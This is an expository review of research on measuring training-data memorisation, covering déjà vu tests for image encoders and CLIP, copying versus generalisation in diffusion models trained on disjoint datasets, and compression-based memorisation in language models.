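A and B come from the same source, so the two models should have learned much the same correlations. The only systematic difference is that the target model trained on the photographs under test. If it is consistently better at guessing their hidden objects, the advantage must come from training on those photographs, so the accuracy gap measures memorisation.

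The reference model in this comparison is trained without any of the tested photographs in A, whereas the leave-one-out score omits only one. If A contains two nearly identical photographs and B contains neither, the déjà vu test can therefore count both as memorised, even though each would have a low leave-one-out score.

### The black swan and the dam

For the crop of water from the black swan photograph described earlier, the target model's neighbours in X are black swans. In slides for *Measuring Déjà vu Memorization Efficiently*, Kokhlikyan, Jayaraman and colleagues (2025) report that the reference model predicts "water snake". This is a sensible prediction of what might be in the water, and correlation alone probably couldn't provide a much better one.

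The same pair of SimCLR encoders can show correlation in one photograph of a dam and memorisation in another. In the first photograph, the crop includes part of a concrete structure attached to the dam. Such structures are common in pictures of dams, and both encoders place the crop among dams, so the association can be explained by correlation. In the second, the crop shows only water. The reference model places it near sea turtles and submarines, while all its neighbours in the target model are dams. Many ImageNet classes contain things found in water, so the target model must have memorised an association between this patch of water and a dam.

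Some encoders also retained details that ImageNet labels don't record. ImageNet has a single class for badgers, but an encoder trained with VICReg, another self-supervised method, retrieved the correct species, European or American, for two photographs of each, given only crops with no sign of a badger. For aircraft carriers, it retrieved ships in the same orientation as the hidden one, either facing the camera or side-on. Meehan and colleagues picked these examples by hand from the 40 most confident cases in each class, so they show that encoders can retain such details but not how often this happens.

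The researchers also visualised the results by averaging the representations of the five nearest public photographs and passing the average to a separate image generator trained on X. The fine detail in these reconstructions therefore comes from the public photographs and the generator, while the evidence of memorisation is in which neighbours the target model selects.

### The déjà vu score and the four outcomes

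A model's guess is more trustworthy when, say, 95 of its 100 neighbours are dams than when the neighbours are split among dozens of classes. Meehan and colleagues use the level of agreement among the neighbours as a measure of confidence. For the 1% of training photographs on which the VICReg encoder was most confident, its guesses were nearly 95% accurate. Calculating confidence doesn't require the true labels, so an attacker could use it to find the photographs most exposed by the model.

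The déjà vu score at confidence level p is the target model's accuracy on its most confident p% of photographs minus the reference model's accuracy on its own most confident p%. With 100,000 test photographs and p at 20, if the target model is correct on 12,000 of its 20,000 most confident photographs and the reference model on 6,000 of its own, the score is 60% − 30% = 30%. This is not the share of photographs the target model has memorised, because the score covers only a fifth of them for each model, and the two fifths may contain different photographs. Meehan and colleagues report most scores at 20%, roughly where the gap for VICReg was largest.

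To estimate the share of memorised photographs, they sorted every photograph in A by which models guessed its hidden object.

| | Reference model right | Reference model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Target model right** | Correlated | Memorised |
| **Target model wrong** | Misrepresented | Unassociated |

After 1,000 epochs, more than 15% of the VICReg encoder's training photographs fell into the memorised group. Some were there by chance, because differences between two training runs can place an ambiguous crop among the right neighbours in one encoder and the wrong ones in the other. The size of the misrepresented group shows how often this happens, since the reference model was not trained on those photographs. That group stayed below 5% in every setting, so subtracting it leaves at least 10% of the training set as memorised.

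This subtraction gives the same number as the overall accuracy gap. The target model's accuracy is the correlated share plus the memorised share, and the reference model's is the correlated share plus the misrepresented share, so subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels the correlated share. If neither model had retained anything about individual photographs, the models would be interchangeable, and the memorised and misrepresented shares would be about equal.

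The 10% is an estimate for the whole set and does not identify which photographs are in the memorised group by chance. It also misses some memorisation. A photograph that the target model has memorised still counts as correlated if the background is enough to infer the object, and a photograph may count as unassociated if the model has retained the object's colour but not its class.

### What raises the score

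VICReg's score rose from under 10% to over 30% between 250 and 1,000 epochs. Training this long is normal for these methods, and VICReg and SimCLR were both trained for 1,000 epochs in their original papers.

Encoders trained for 1,000 epochs on 100,000 photographs had nearly the same score as those trained on 500,000. Over the same range, the gap between a linear classifier's accuracy on training and held-out photographs, which is the usual check for overfitting, shrank by more than half. A developer who relied on that gap would conclude that more data had removed most of the problem. The two measures probably differ because the linear classifier works with pictures in which the object is visible, and an encoder can represent those well whether or not it has also associated their backgrounds with the objects.

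The training objective (the loss the encoder learns to reduce) made a large difference. The table gives Meehan and colleagues' scores at the 20% confidence level and the held-out accuracy of a linear classifier trained on the representations from each part of the network.

| Training objective | Déjà vu score | Accuracy from backbone | Accuracy from projector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 8.0 | 59.4% | 54.3% |
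| Supervised (with labels) | 8.9 | 61.1% | 55.3% |
| SimCLR | 10.0 | 54.1% | 44.2% |
| DINO | 14.5 | 55.7% | 26.3% |
| Barlow Twins | 30.5 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| VICReg | 33.2 | 55.2% | 40.3% |

All the self-supervised objectives except BYOL produced higher déjà vu scores than supervised training, even though the supervised network had learned to attach labels to random crops and the others had never seen a label. Barlow Twins and SimCLR had almost equal accuracy from the backbone, but the déjà vu score for Barlow Twins was three times as high, so an encoder can reach that accuracy with less memorisation than Barlow Twins produces. Meehan and colleagues could not explain why some objectives produce so much more déjà vu memorisation than others.

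Memorisation also depended strongly on a single setting within one objective. VICReg's loss has an invariance term, which rewards similar representations for views of the same photograph, and other terms that keep the representations varied. With 100,000 photographs, the déjà vu score peaked in a fairly narrow band of invariance weights, close to the recommended value of 25, and fell on either side. Raising the weight further reduced the score sharply with hardly any change in held-out accuracy. This drop is surprising because the invariance term is what ties a background crop to the object in the first place. SimCLR's temperature, which controls how strongly its loss separates similar and dissimilar views, had a similar effect.

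The memorisation score rose with network size from ResNet18 to ResNet101. It also rose with size among vision transformers, a different network design, but less steeply.

The score also depended on where in the encoder the researchers measured it. With VICReg, it was almost zero at the backbone, and most of the memorisation appeared in the last two layers of the projector, so discarding the projector would remove most of what the test detects. With SimCLR, which has a shorter projector, the backbone showed about as much memorisation as the projector. Meehan and colleagues could also reconstruct some training images from a backbone with a low score. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, which used a different measure, also gives reason to look beyond the projector. It found that memorisation increased with depth but that strongly memorising units were spread across the whole encoder.

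Meehan and colleagues fine-tuned a VICReg encoder to classify the photographs in A. During the first five epochs, the encoder's score fell while its held-out accuracy rose. The score then rose, and by epoch 20 it had almost returned to its level before fine-tuning.

### Captions in place of background crops

Jayaraman, Guo and Chaudhuri (2024), in *Déjà vu Memorization in Vision–Language Models*, extended the test to CLIP, a widely used type of model trained on captioned pictures. Training moves the image encoder's representation of each picture towards the text encoder's representation of its caption and away from those of other captions, so the model can find pictures in a collection that match a given caption.

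In this version of the test, a caption replaces the background crop. The researchers again train a target model on A and a reference model on B. They feed a caption from A to each model, retrieve the closest pictures from a separate public set, and use an object detector to list what those pictures contain. Captions seldom mention everything in a picture. One photograph in their data is captioned "Several kitchen workers making dishes in commercial kitchen", but the detector lists 16 kinds of object in it, including a soda can, a belt and a ketchup bottle. Any model that has learned to match captions to pictures should retrieve kitchens with pots and plates. If the target model retrieves more of the unmentioned objects than the reference model does, it has probably retained them from the photograph.

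The comparison uses two standard measures, precision and recall. Precision is the share of the retrieved kinds of object that are also in the training picture, and recall is the share of the training picture's kinds of object that are also in the retrieved pictures. Suppose the pictures each model retrieves contain ten kinds of object in total, and the kitchen photograph contains 16. If six of the target model's ten are in the photograph, its precision is 0.6 and its recall is 6/16, or about 0.38. If four of the reference model's ten are in the photograph, its precision is 0.4 and its recall is 4/16, or 0.25.

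To summarise a whole training set, Jayaraman and colleagues define the population precision gap as

$$\mathrm{PPG}=\frac{\#\{z\in A:\mathrm{prec}_A(z)>\mathrm{prec}_B(z)\}-\#\{z\in A:\mathrm{prec}_A(z)<\mathrm{prec}_B(z)\}}{\#A}$$

Here z is a picture with its caption, and prec_A and prec_B are the precision of the target and reference models. The population recall gap has the same form. Both gaps are like the memorised share minus the misrepresented share, since they subtract the cases where the reference model does better from those where the target model does better. Neither depends on the size of the advantage in each case, so many tiny advantages can give the same gap as many large ones.

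If a training picture also appeared in the public set, the target model could retrieve the picture itself, and the test would overstate memorisation. If it appeared in both A and B, the reference model would also have trained on it, and the test would understate memorisation. The researchers therefore removed near-duplicates from LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, and kept only one picture per caption from a licensed Shutterstock collection.

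They trained models on between one million and 50 million pairs for 200 epochs. With ten million LAION pairs, the precision gap was 9.1% and the recall gap 9.2%. In both collections, memorisation fell as the training set grew, which differs from Meehan and colleagues' result for image encoders. However, Meehan and colleagues stopped at 500,000 photographs, and the studies used different measures. The score at 20% confidence covers the cases most likely to involve memorisation, whereas the population gaps cover every pair. Even in the CLIP models, a small group of pairs showed much stronger memorisation than average. When the pairs were ranked by how close the caption was to its nearest public picture, the gaps for the top ten exceeded 0.3.

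They also tried four ways of reducing memorisation in the model trained on ten million pairs. Hiding a random 30% of the caption tokens during training gave the best trade-off between memorisation and accuracy. It cut the precision gap from 9.1% to 3.4% and the recall gap from 9.2% to 3.8%, while accuracy at classifying ImageNet photographs without training on their labels fell from 25.2% to 24.1%. Hiding half of the tokens reduced the gaps to 3.0% and 1.9%. Researchers disagree about whether reducing memorisation in CLIP has to lower accuracy. Stopping after 20 epochs instead of 200 left some memorisation and made the model less accurate. Raising weight decay from 0.1 to 0.3 improved accuracy and lowered memorisation somewhat, probably because the default setting suited larger datasets. Lowering the temperature setting from 100 to 25 reduced accuracy and increased memorisation.

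### Testing a finished model with a simpler reference

The two-model test is impractical for most released encoders. Their developers have usually trained them on all the available data, leaving no comparable data for a second encoder, and training another at the same scale takes a lot of compute. Kokhlikyan and colleagues replace the reference model with a method that needs much less compute to estimate how well the background alone predicts the object.

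Their definition makes the target of this estimate explicit. Divide an example z into a visible part v, such as the background, and a hidden part t, such as the object's label. Let μ(t | v) be the probability of t given v in the data source, f the encoder, and h a rule that turns the encoder's representation of v into a guess. The example counts as memorised if there is a rule h for which

$$h(f,v)=t\qquad\text{and}\qquad\arg\max_{t'}\mu(t'\mid v)\neq t$$

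The first condition means the guess is right. The second means a different object is the most probable one for such a background, so even someone who knew the data source perfectly would have guessed wrong. If nearly all patches of water in the source were next to black swans, the second condition would fail and the swan would not count as memorised.

The literal definition is too broad, because a rule that always answers "black swan" would satisfy the first condition for every black swan. The actual test avoids this by using the same nearest-neighbour vote for every photograph.

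The definition can also disagree with the leave-one-out approach on individual examples. An encoder trained without the swan photograph might guess "black swan" by luck. The photograph would then meet the definition of déjà vu memorisation, although leaving it out had made no difference. Conversely, an encoder might need one more example to learn a genuine correlation. Kokhlikyan and colleagues argue from classical learning theory that the two approaches should still give similar overall rates of memorisation for models that generalise well.

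Nobody knows μ exactly, so the one-model test estimates it in one of two ways. The more direct way is to train an ordinary classifier, a ResNet50, to predict the label from background crops. The cheaper way uses an object detector and a naive Bayes classifier, which treats the detected objects as independent clues:

$$P(t\mid v)\propto P(t)\prod_k P(o_k\mid t)$$

Here the o_k are the objects detected in the background. Suppose the detector finds a pole and water. For the class "gondola", the classifier multiplies together the share of photographs that show gondolas, the share of gondola backgrounds that contain a pole, and the share of gondola backgrounds that contain water. It does the same for every other class and picks the one with the largest product. In both versions, the researchers fit the classifier on 300,000 photographs and measure memorisation on another 300,000, so that the classifier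 can't have memorised the test photographs.

On average, the references that needed less compute worked well. In encoders they trained themselves, Kokhlikyan and colleagues found similar déjà vu memorisation with the ResNet50 and with a second encoder. Both tests gave high scores to VICReg and Barlow Twins and much lower ones to DINO. The naive Bayes scores depended on how many detected objects the classifier used. With more objects, it became better at recognising correlations, and the measured memorisation fell. A weak reference therefore exaggerates memorisation, because it fails to predict objects that a stronger one would infer from the background.

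Results for individual photographs are much less reliable. Across six reference models, including three self-supervised encoders, the predictions agreed for only about 40% of photographs. The references that take little compute are not the only cause, since the three encoders also overlapped by only about 40% in the photographs they got right, despite having trained on the same data. Whether a photograph counts as memorised can therefore depend on which reference the researchers use. Agreement was higher for more confident predictions. Among photographs that all three encoders got right, the ResNet50 got 58% right overall but 86% of those with the most confident predictions. The test is thus better suited to comparing encoders than to deciding whether an encoder has memorised a particular photograph.

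The one-model test found less memorisation in the released versions of VICReg, Barlow Twins and DINO, which had trained on all of ImageNet, than in the versions trained on 300,000 photographs. DINO again memorised the least. Kokhlikyan and colleagues suggest that the larger training sets helped the released models generalise better. That fits the CLIP results on dataset size but not Meehan and colleagues' nearly constant score, so the effect of more data on memorisation in image encoders remains unsettled.

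For image-text models, the low-compute reference is a text model that was not trained on the pictures. It finds the public captions closest in meaning to the training caption and predicts that the training picture contains the objects in the pictures paired with those captions. Using the ten closest captions and the ten most likely objects, this test gave a precision gap of 0.07 and a recall gap of 0.06 for a CLIP model trained on 40 million Shutterstock pairs, compared with 0.06 for both in the two-model test. A released CLIP model trained on about 15 million pairs from another collection, YFCC, had gaps of 0.07 for both. Because the figures are nearly equal and the datasets differ, they are not evidence that released CLIP models memorise less than experimental ones.

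### Objections to the object-based test

Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, object that the image-text test depends on a public set that resembles the training data and on an object detector that may fail on unusual pictures. Jayaraman and colleagues had already noticed detector errors, such as polar bears labelled as jaguarundis (a wild cat), but argue that these largely cancel out because the same detector serves both models. That argument works for consistent mislabelling but less well for objects that the detector misses altogether, because the test then cannot count either model's retrieval of them. The test may therefore underestimate memorisation of unusual pictures, which models tend to memorise most.

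Wang and colleagues' alternative, CLIPMem, needs no detector. It measures how closely a model matches a picture with its own caption, then subtracts how closely the model matches the picture with unrelated captions and the caption with unrelated pictures. The memorisation score is this result for a model trained with the pair minus the result for a model trained without it. In an experiment on COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, Wang and colleagues gave 500 training pictures wrong captions. These pairs had an average CLIPMem score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correctly captioned pairs in the same model. The déjà vu test is poorly suited to detecting memorisation of wrong captions because it looks for objects that are in the picture.

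*Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization* applies a similar idea to encoders trained on pictures alone. It takes two encoders, only one of which trained on a given picture, and compares how close together each places altered views of that picture. The picture counts as strongly memorised if the views are much closer together in the encoder that trained on it.

These measures detect memorisation that doesn't involve recognisable objects, but they don't show what someone could learn about the picture from the model. The déjà vu test does, because it produces a guess about something hidden, such as the species of badger. CLIPMem also requires a model trained without the pair, so it can't replace the one-model test for released encoders.

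Training a model on invented facts is another way to avoid confusing memorisation with correlation. In *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models*, Wen, Huang and colleagues (2025) used images of 100 fictional people to fine-tune a model that answers questions about pictures. They found that the model could then name some of these people from written descriptions, though less accurately than from new images of them.

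## Image generators trained on disjoint data: when two models draw the same picture

An image generator, unlike the encoders in the déjà vu test, can produce pictures that show what it has memorised, so researchers can train two generators on disjoint sets of pictures and compare their outputs. Most of these experiments use diffusion models.

To train a diffusion model, a program adds random noise to a training picture, and a network called the denoiser estimates the clean picture from the noisy one. The loss is the squared difference between the estimate and the original, summed over the pixels. Training covers every noise level, from faint grain to pure static. To generate a picture, the program starts from pure static and applies the denoiser many times, removing a little noise at each step.

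### Why the lowest loss means copying

A simple formula describes the denoiser with the lowest possible training loss. Let y_1, …, y_N be the training pictures and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Any of the N pictures could have produced a given noisy picture x, if the right noise happened to be added to it. Under a squared loss, the best estimate is the average of these candidates, weighted by how probable each one is given x. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, give the result for Gaussian noise, which is equivalent to

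$$D^*(x,\sigma)=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i\,y_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}w_i},\qquad w_i=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-y_i\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here ‖x − y_i‖² is the squared distance between the noisy picture and training picture i. Suppose there are only two training pictures, at squared distances of 100 and 110 from x. When σ is 10, their weights are 51% and 49%, so the estimate is a blur of both. When σ is 1, the nearer picture gets 99.3% of the weight. When σ is 0.5, the farther picture's weight is about two billionths.

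With N training pictures, D* likewise returns the average of the whole set at very high noise and the single nearest picture as the noise disappears. Generation ends at almost no noise, so a generator that used D* would always finish on a training picture, and the starting noise would determine only which one.

A diffusion model that reaches the minimum of its training loss can only copy its training images, so a generator that produces new pictures must have fallen short of that minimum. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, contrast this with supervised learning, where a classifier can fit every training label and still do well on new images.

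Real diffusion models reach this state only on small training sets. Gu, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On Memorization in Diffusion Models*, trained a standard model on subsets of CIFAR-10. They counted a generated picture as a copy if its distance to the nearest training picture was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Training on all 50,000 pictures produced no copies among 10,000 samples, but when the model was trained on 1,000 pictures for ten times the usual number of epochs, over 90% of its samples were copies. Most of the experiments below use the same test, which misses a perfect copy of any picture that appears twice in the training set, because the copy is equally close to both versions.

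### Two training sets and one starting noise

Measuring copying can reveal when a generator reproduces its training set, but not whether its new pictures depend on that particular set. Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues tested for this dependence in *Generalization in Diffusion Models Arises from Geometry-Adaptive Harmonic Representations* (2023), using photographs of celebrities' faces. They removed duplicates, drew two non-overlapping sets of N faces, and trained one denoiser on each. They then generated a picture from each model, starting from the same noise.

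| Faces per model | What the two models produced |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Different pictures, each nearly identical to one in the model's own training set |
| 1,000 | Pictures similar to a training example but distorted in places |
| 100,000 | Nearly the same picture, resembling nothing in either training set |

With 100,000 faces, the denoisers also did equally well on training and held-out pictures at every noise level. Kadkhodaie and colleagues consider the agreement between the two models much stronger evidence of generalisation than this match in average performance. They also obtained results for bedroom photographs and another network design.

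Some algebra explains what the comparison measures. Let D_A(x) and D_B(x) be the estimates of two denoisers trained on independent sets from the same source, and let D̄(x) be the average estimate over all the sets that the source could have supplied. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_A(x)-D_B(x)\rVert^2=2\,\mathbb{E}\,\lVert D_A(x)-\bar D(x)\rVert^2$$

The expectation on the right is the variance, which is how much a denoiser's output depends on its particular training set. Estimating it takes only two models and doesn't require knowing the ideal denoiser for the source. If the variance is close to zero, replacing every training picture with a new one would hardly change the output, so the output can contain very little information about any of the original pictures.

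Agreement between networks doesn't measure bias, the distance between the average denoiser and the ideal one. Two networks that produced the same grey square for every input would agree perfectly. Kadkhodaie and colleagues therefore looked at the quality of the pictures too, though they noted that good-looking pictures don't guarantee low bias. They also trained denoisers on artificial images for which they knew roughly what the best denoiser would do. The networks came close to the best denoiser on images made of smooth regions with smooth outlines, but fell short of it on some simpler families of images.

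Two models can disagree for reasons other than their training data, such as their random starting parameters, so disagreement alone does not prove memorisation. With the smallest training sets, the evidence of memorisation is clear because each model's output matches a picture that only that model trained on. Small disagreements are harder to interpret. Pavlova and Wei (2025), in *Diffusion models under low-noise regime*, reproduced the agreement between models trained on 100,000 faces each, then gave both models slightly noisy versions of real photographs. At the lowest noise level, the directions in which the two models changed the picture had a cosine similarity of only 0.55, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But a denoiser trained on 100,000 faces did about equally well on training and test pictures, so this disagreement is weak evidence of memorisation.

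*A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models* (2026) analyses where models trained on disjoint data disagree, using linear denoisers, which are much simpler than full image generators, trained on 1,000 faces each. At high noise, the denoisers differed in the overall layout of the face, and at low noise, in small details such as bright reflections. The differences shrank as the training sets grew, in both the theory and the measurements.

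In *Information-Theoretic Scaling Laws for Generative Diffusion Training*, Pai, Stančević and colleagues (2026) quantified the comparison with model information, which is how much a generated picture reveals about which model produced it. It is zero if the picture is equally likely to have come from any model trained on the same source, and very large if each model only copies its own training set. They trained four models on independent draws from ImageNet for each of twelve training set sizes, from 10 to 100,000 pictures, and repeated this for four network sizes.

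Model information stayed near its maximum while the models copied, then fell as the training sets grew, eventually in inverse proportion to their size. The transition from copying to generalising was gradual, spanning more than a tenfold increase in training pictures. Pai and colleagues suggest that networks memorise some parts of the data more easily than others, so different parts stop being memorised at different training-set sizes. Larger networks needed more pictures to complete the transition. Samples at the end of it were new but blurred, and they became more realistic as the training sets grew further. The estimate of model information never reached zero, partly because models trained on identical data also differ from run to run.

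### When copying begins

Kadkhodaie and colleagues compared finished models. In *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing*, Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart (2025) compared two models throughout training on disjoint sets of 2,048 faces. For a long time, the models generated nearly identical pictures from the same noise, although the sets were small enough for both to memorise eventually. Then the pictures diverged, and each model's output grew steadily more similar to its own training faces. So a network can first generalise and later memorise while training on the same data.

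To measure copying, Favero and colleagues trained models with about 500 million parameters on between 2,048 and 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures. In each run, the training and validation losses fell together and then separated, and copies began to appear at about that time. After 262,144 training steps, copies made up 1% of the samples for the largest training set and up to 100% for the smaller ones. When the researchers stopped training on the largest set at the separation point, none of the samples were copies, and the samples scored best on a standard measure of quality and variety.

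The number of steps before copying began grew roughly in proportion to the number of training pictures. Favero and colleagues found the same pattern when they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion, which generates pictures from text descriptions, and in a text diffusion model, which fills in hidden characters instead of removing noise from pixels.

Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, found this pattern independently by training a network with four million parameters on small grey pictures of faces. The network produced good pictures after about 100,000 steps, however many faces were in the training set, but it began copying after about 300 steps per training face. At that rate, a model trained on 1,024 faces starts copying after roughly 300,000 steps, and one trained on 32,768 faces after nearly ten million. A larger training set therefore gives a longer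 period in which the model produces good pictures without copying. With about 330 faces, copying would begin as soon as the pictures became good.

Stopping training early prevents copying but can't make up for too little data. Favero and colleagues showed this with strings generated by an artificial grammar, where they could check whether each output obeyed the rules. Learning all the rules took about 4,096 examples. A model trained on 16,384 examples produced mostly valid new strings long before it copied any, whereas one trained on 256 produced valid strings only once it had begun to copy its training examples.

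### Why larger training sets delay it

Both groups explain the delay by splitting what the network has to learn into two parts. The first is the ideal denoiser for the whole source, which is fairly smooth and doesn't depend on the training set. The second is the difference between this denoiser and the exact minimiser D*. At low noise, this difference consists of a narrow pull towards each training picture.

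Each narrow pull matters only for noisy versions of one picture, which make up a fraction 1/N of the training inputs. The larger the training set, the less the loss falls when the network fits any one of them, and the more slowly training gets there. Favero and colleagues make this exact for kernel regression, a method that behaves like a certain kind of very wide neural network and is simple enough to solve. The time needed to learn the smooth part doesn't depend on N, while the time needed to memorise satisfies

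$$\tau_{\text{mem}}\gtrsim\frac{N}{\sigma^{\nu}}$$

where ν depends on how smooth the kernel is. Doubling the training set doubles the bound, and so does halving the noise level if ν is 1. Bonnaire and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a two-layer network with a fixed, random first layer. With enough parameters and data, the learning speeds in that network split into two well-separated groups. The fast group produces generalisation, and the slow one, whose time grows with N, produces memorisation.

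Bonnaire and colleagues call this effect implicit dynamical regularisation. It is implicit because it keeps the network away from the copying solution without a penalty added to the loss. The effect is temporary as long as the network is large enough to represent D*. Once the training set exceeds a certain size, which depends on the network, memorisation does not appear however long training lasts.

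Bonnaire and colleagues found that larger training sets delayed memorisation in proportion to their size, even when all models had seen each of their pictures equally often. They used the entire training set at every step because, with a fixed batch size, a model trained on a larger set has seen each picture fewer times after the same number of steps, which could itself explain the delay. Favero and colleagues also found that the onset of memorisation, counted in steps, hardly changed between small batches and the full training set.

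Marion and Wu got a different result on CIFAR-10. In their runs, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps before memorisation began, so the number of passes through the data stayed about the same. They used batches of 16 to 128 pictures, so repetition may matter more when batches are small. The three papers agree that larger training sets delay memorisation, but not on whether to count steps or passes.

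### Capacity, training dynamics and architecture

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why diffusion models produce new pictures. The oldest is limited capacity: the network is too small to represent D* for a large training set. Gu and colleagues estimated the size of the largest training set for which at least 90% of a model's samples were copies. This size was about 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures for their standard network and about 5,000 for a network 2.5 times as wide. Making the network deeper first raised this number and then lowered it, so it does not depend only on the number of parameters.

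Buchanan, Pai and colleagues (2025), in *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models*, made the capacity explanation precise enough to predict when memorisation becomes dominant. Using artificial data from a known source, they compared two hypothetical denoisers, one that is ideal for the source and one that stores as many training examples as a model of a given size can hold. They proposed that a trained model of that size memorises if the storing denoiser would have the lower training loss. In their experiments, this rule predicted, with very little error, the model size at which memorisation became dominant.

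Capacity can't explain the early-stopping results, however. The 16,384 CIFAR-10 pictures in Favero and colleagues' largest set contain about 50 million colour values, a tenth of the number of parameters in the network. The network was big enough to memorise the pictures, and eventually began to, but it produced no copies when they stopped training early. Neither the network nor the data changed, so training dynamics must account for the difference.

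The network's architecture helps explain what the models learn before they memorise. Kadkhodaie and colleagues found that their denoisers break a picture into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and fill its smooth regions, then keep the strong patterns and suppress the weak ones. The denoisers did this even for artificial images on which another method would have worked better, so the preference comes at least partly from the network and its training. This preference suits photographs well, and sharing it would lead two models to the same picture.

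These explanations are compatible. Capacity determines whether a network can copy its training set, training dynamics determine how long that takes, and architecture influences what the network learns in the meantime. Marion and Wu note that researchers still understand little about how the three interact. In their experiments, larger training sets delayed memorisation and improved the best pictures a model made before it started memorising. Larger networks also improved those pictures but memorised sooner, so a simple ratio of network size to data size can't explain both results.

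Marion and Wu argue that the question of why large diffusion models don't memorise is "largely resolved". The training time needed for copying is proportional to the size of the training set, and for large sets it exceeds any reasonable training budget. They want researchers to study what models learn before copying begins, and to distinguish novelty (not copying) from fidelity (matching the real source). Standard quality scores don't distinguish the two. In their runs, comparing samples with training pictures gave almost the same scores as comparing them with test pictures, even as the model went from generating new pictures to copying.

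The argument is convincing for typical samples from large training sets, but it doesn't cover every picture. The onset times describe when a noticeable share of samples become copies, and a model can reproduce a few pictures long before that. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of Imagen, a large Google generator. Its developers reported no overfitting, but other researchers got it to reproduce some of its training pictures almost exactly. López Amado and colleagues found that a generator may also retain pictures that never appear among its samples.

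### Memorisation before and without copies

Garnier-Brun and colleagues looked more closely at the period when models seem to agree. They trained 15 models on sets of 1,024 faces and measured how much the outputs of pairs trained on disjoint sets differed when generated from the same noise. The outputs became more alike early in training, then began to diverge well before the test loss reached its minimum. By the time the loss reached that minimum, some generated faces had features of the nearest training face without being copies. The average share of copies stayed below 0.1% throughout.

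Favero and colleagues found that the two models drew nearly identical pictures until the training and test losses separated, but the finer measurement shows that dependence on the training set starts sooner, while the model is still improving on new data. Garnier-Brun and colleagues conclude that stopping training early, at the lowest test loss, may not be enough where privacy is critical.

To find the cause, they used artificial sequences built from simple patterns nested inside larger ones, for which they could calculate the ideal denoiser. The models learned the small patterns first, and at that stage the choice of training sequences made no difference. When there were too few data to determine the largest patterns, the models approximated them from the particular sequences in their training set. These approximations improved the test loss but also made the model depend on the examples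 it had seen. With 70,000 training sequences, the effect became negligible.

Kaiser and Kollmann found a related effect in released models, including ones trained on ImageNet. They call it structural memorisation, meaning a systematic difference between a model's behaviour on training pictures and on unseen ones, whether or not it copies any. They added the same amount of noise to training and validation pictures and had the model denoise both. At each noise level, they subtracted the average squared error on training pictures from the average on validation pictures, then divided by the training error. If the error is 0.10 on training pictures and 0.13 on validation pictures, this relative gap is 0.3. They found a gap in every model and dataset they tested, and it was larger with longer training, larger models and smaller training sets.

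Nearly all of the gap occurred at intermediate noise levels, and the formula for D* suggests why. At very high noise, the best guess is close to the average of all the pictures, whatever the original. At very low noise, the input is already close to the original. In between, D* pulls a noisy picture towards the nearest training pictures, which improves the guess if the original is one of them and worsens it if it isn't. *Two Calm Ends and the Wild Middle* (2026) likewise places memorisation in an intermediate "danger zone" of noise levels, and Rao and Moyer found the signal strongest halfway between noise and picture in a related family of generators. The ordinary loss gap averages over all noise levels, which may be why Rao and Moyer found it so uninformative.

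Labels make the gap larger. Kaiser and Kollmann retrained a model on CIFAR-10 several times, dividing the same pictures into more classes each time and giving the model each picture's class. The gap grew with the number of classes. When a model is given the label, the exact minimiser averages only over training pictures with that label, so those pictures act like a smaller training set. That would also explain why, when Gu and colleagues attached random labels to the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, over 65% of the samples were copies of training pictures, compared with none without the labels.

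Kaiser and Kollmann also checked whether the effect carries over to generation, where the model starts from pure noise rather than a noisy photograph. They had the model predict the clean result from half-finished pictures, and compared each prediction with the 20 most similar training pictures and the 20 most similar validation pictures of the same class. The predictions were closer to the training pictures, and the difference grew with longer training and larger models. Their similarity to the validation pictures did not fall, so the samples became both more realistic and more dependent on the training set. Kaiser and Kollmann leave open how this difference relates to copying in the finished pictures or to leaks of private data.

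## Measuring memorisation in bits

Comparing models trained on different data can show that a passage or picture affected a model, but not how much information the model holds in total. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measures memorisation in bits by treating a language model as a text compressor. Bits can be added up over a whole training set and the total compared with the size of the model.

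### How a probability becomes a code length

A good compression code gives short descriptions to likely messages and longer descriptions to unlikely ones. If eight messages are equally likely, each has a probability of 1/8, and three bits are enough to tell them apart. In general, the best code uses about −log₂ p bits for a message of probability p, so halving the probability adds one bit.

A language model can supply the probabilities one token at a time, and the code lengths of the tokens add up to the code length of the passage. A word with a probability of 0.9 takes 0.15 bits, and a digit with a probability of 0.1 takes 3.3 bits. This total is the cross-entropy loss summed over the passage, using base-2 logarithms. Arithmetic coding can turn the probabilities into a compressed file of almost exactly this length.

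Decompressing the file requires the same model, but the code length doesn't include the model's size. If the model's parameters hold a passage, the compressed file can be tiny because most of the information is in the model. Unusually good compression therefore suggests that the model holds information about the passage.

### From code length to unintended memorisation

A passage may also compress well because it is ordinary English, so Morris and colleagues subtract what a reference model already explains. Let x be the passage, θ the reference model and θ̂ the target model, and let H(x | ·) be the length of the shortest description of x for someone who has the models listed after the bar. Unintended memorisation is

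$$\mathrm{mem}(x)=H(x\mid\theta)-H(x\mid\theta,\hat\theta)$$

No general method can compute the shortest description, so they use code lengths instead. For the second term, they take whichever of the two models gives the shorter code:

$$\mathrm{mem}(x)\approx-\log_2 p_{\theta}(x)+\log_2\max\{p_{\theta}(x),\,p_{\hat\theta}(x)\}$$

Suppose a passage takes 100 bits under the reference model and 40 under the target model. With both models available, the shorter code is 40 bits, so the target has memorised 60 bits. The target assigns the passage a probability 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion) times as high as the reference does. If the passage instead takes 115 bits under the target, the shorter code is the reference's 100 bits, and the measured memorisation is zero.

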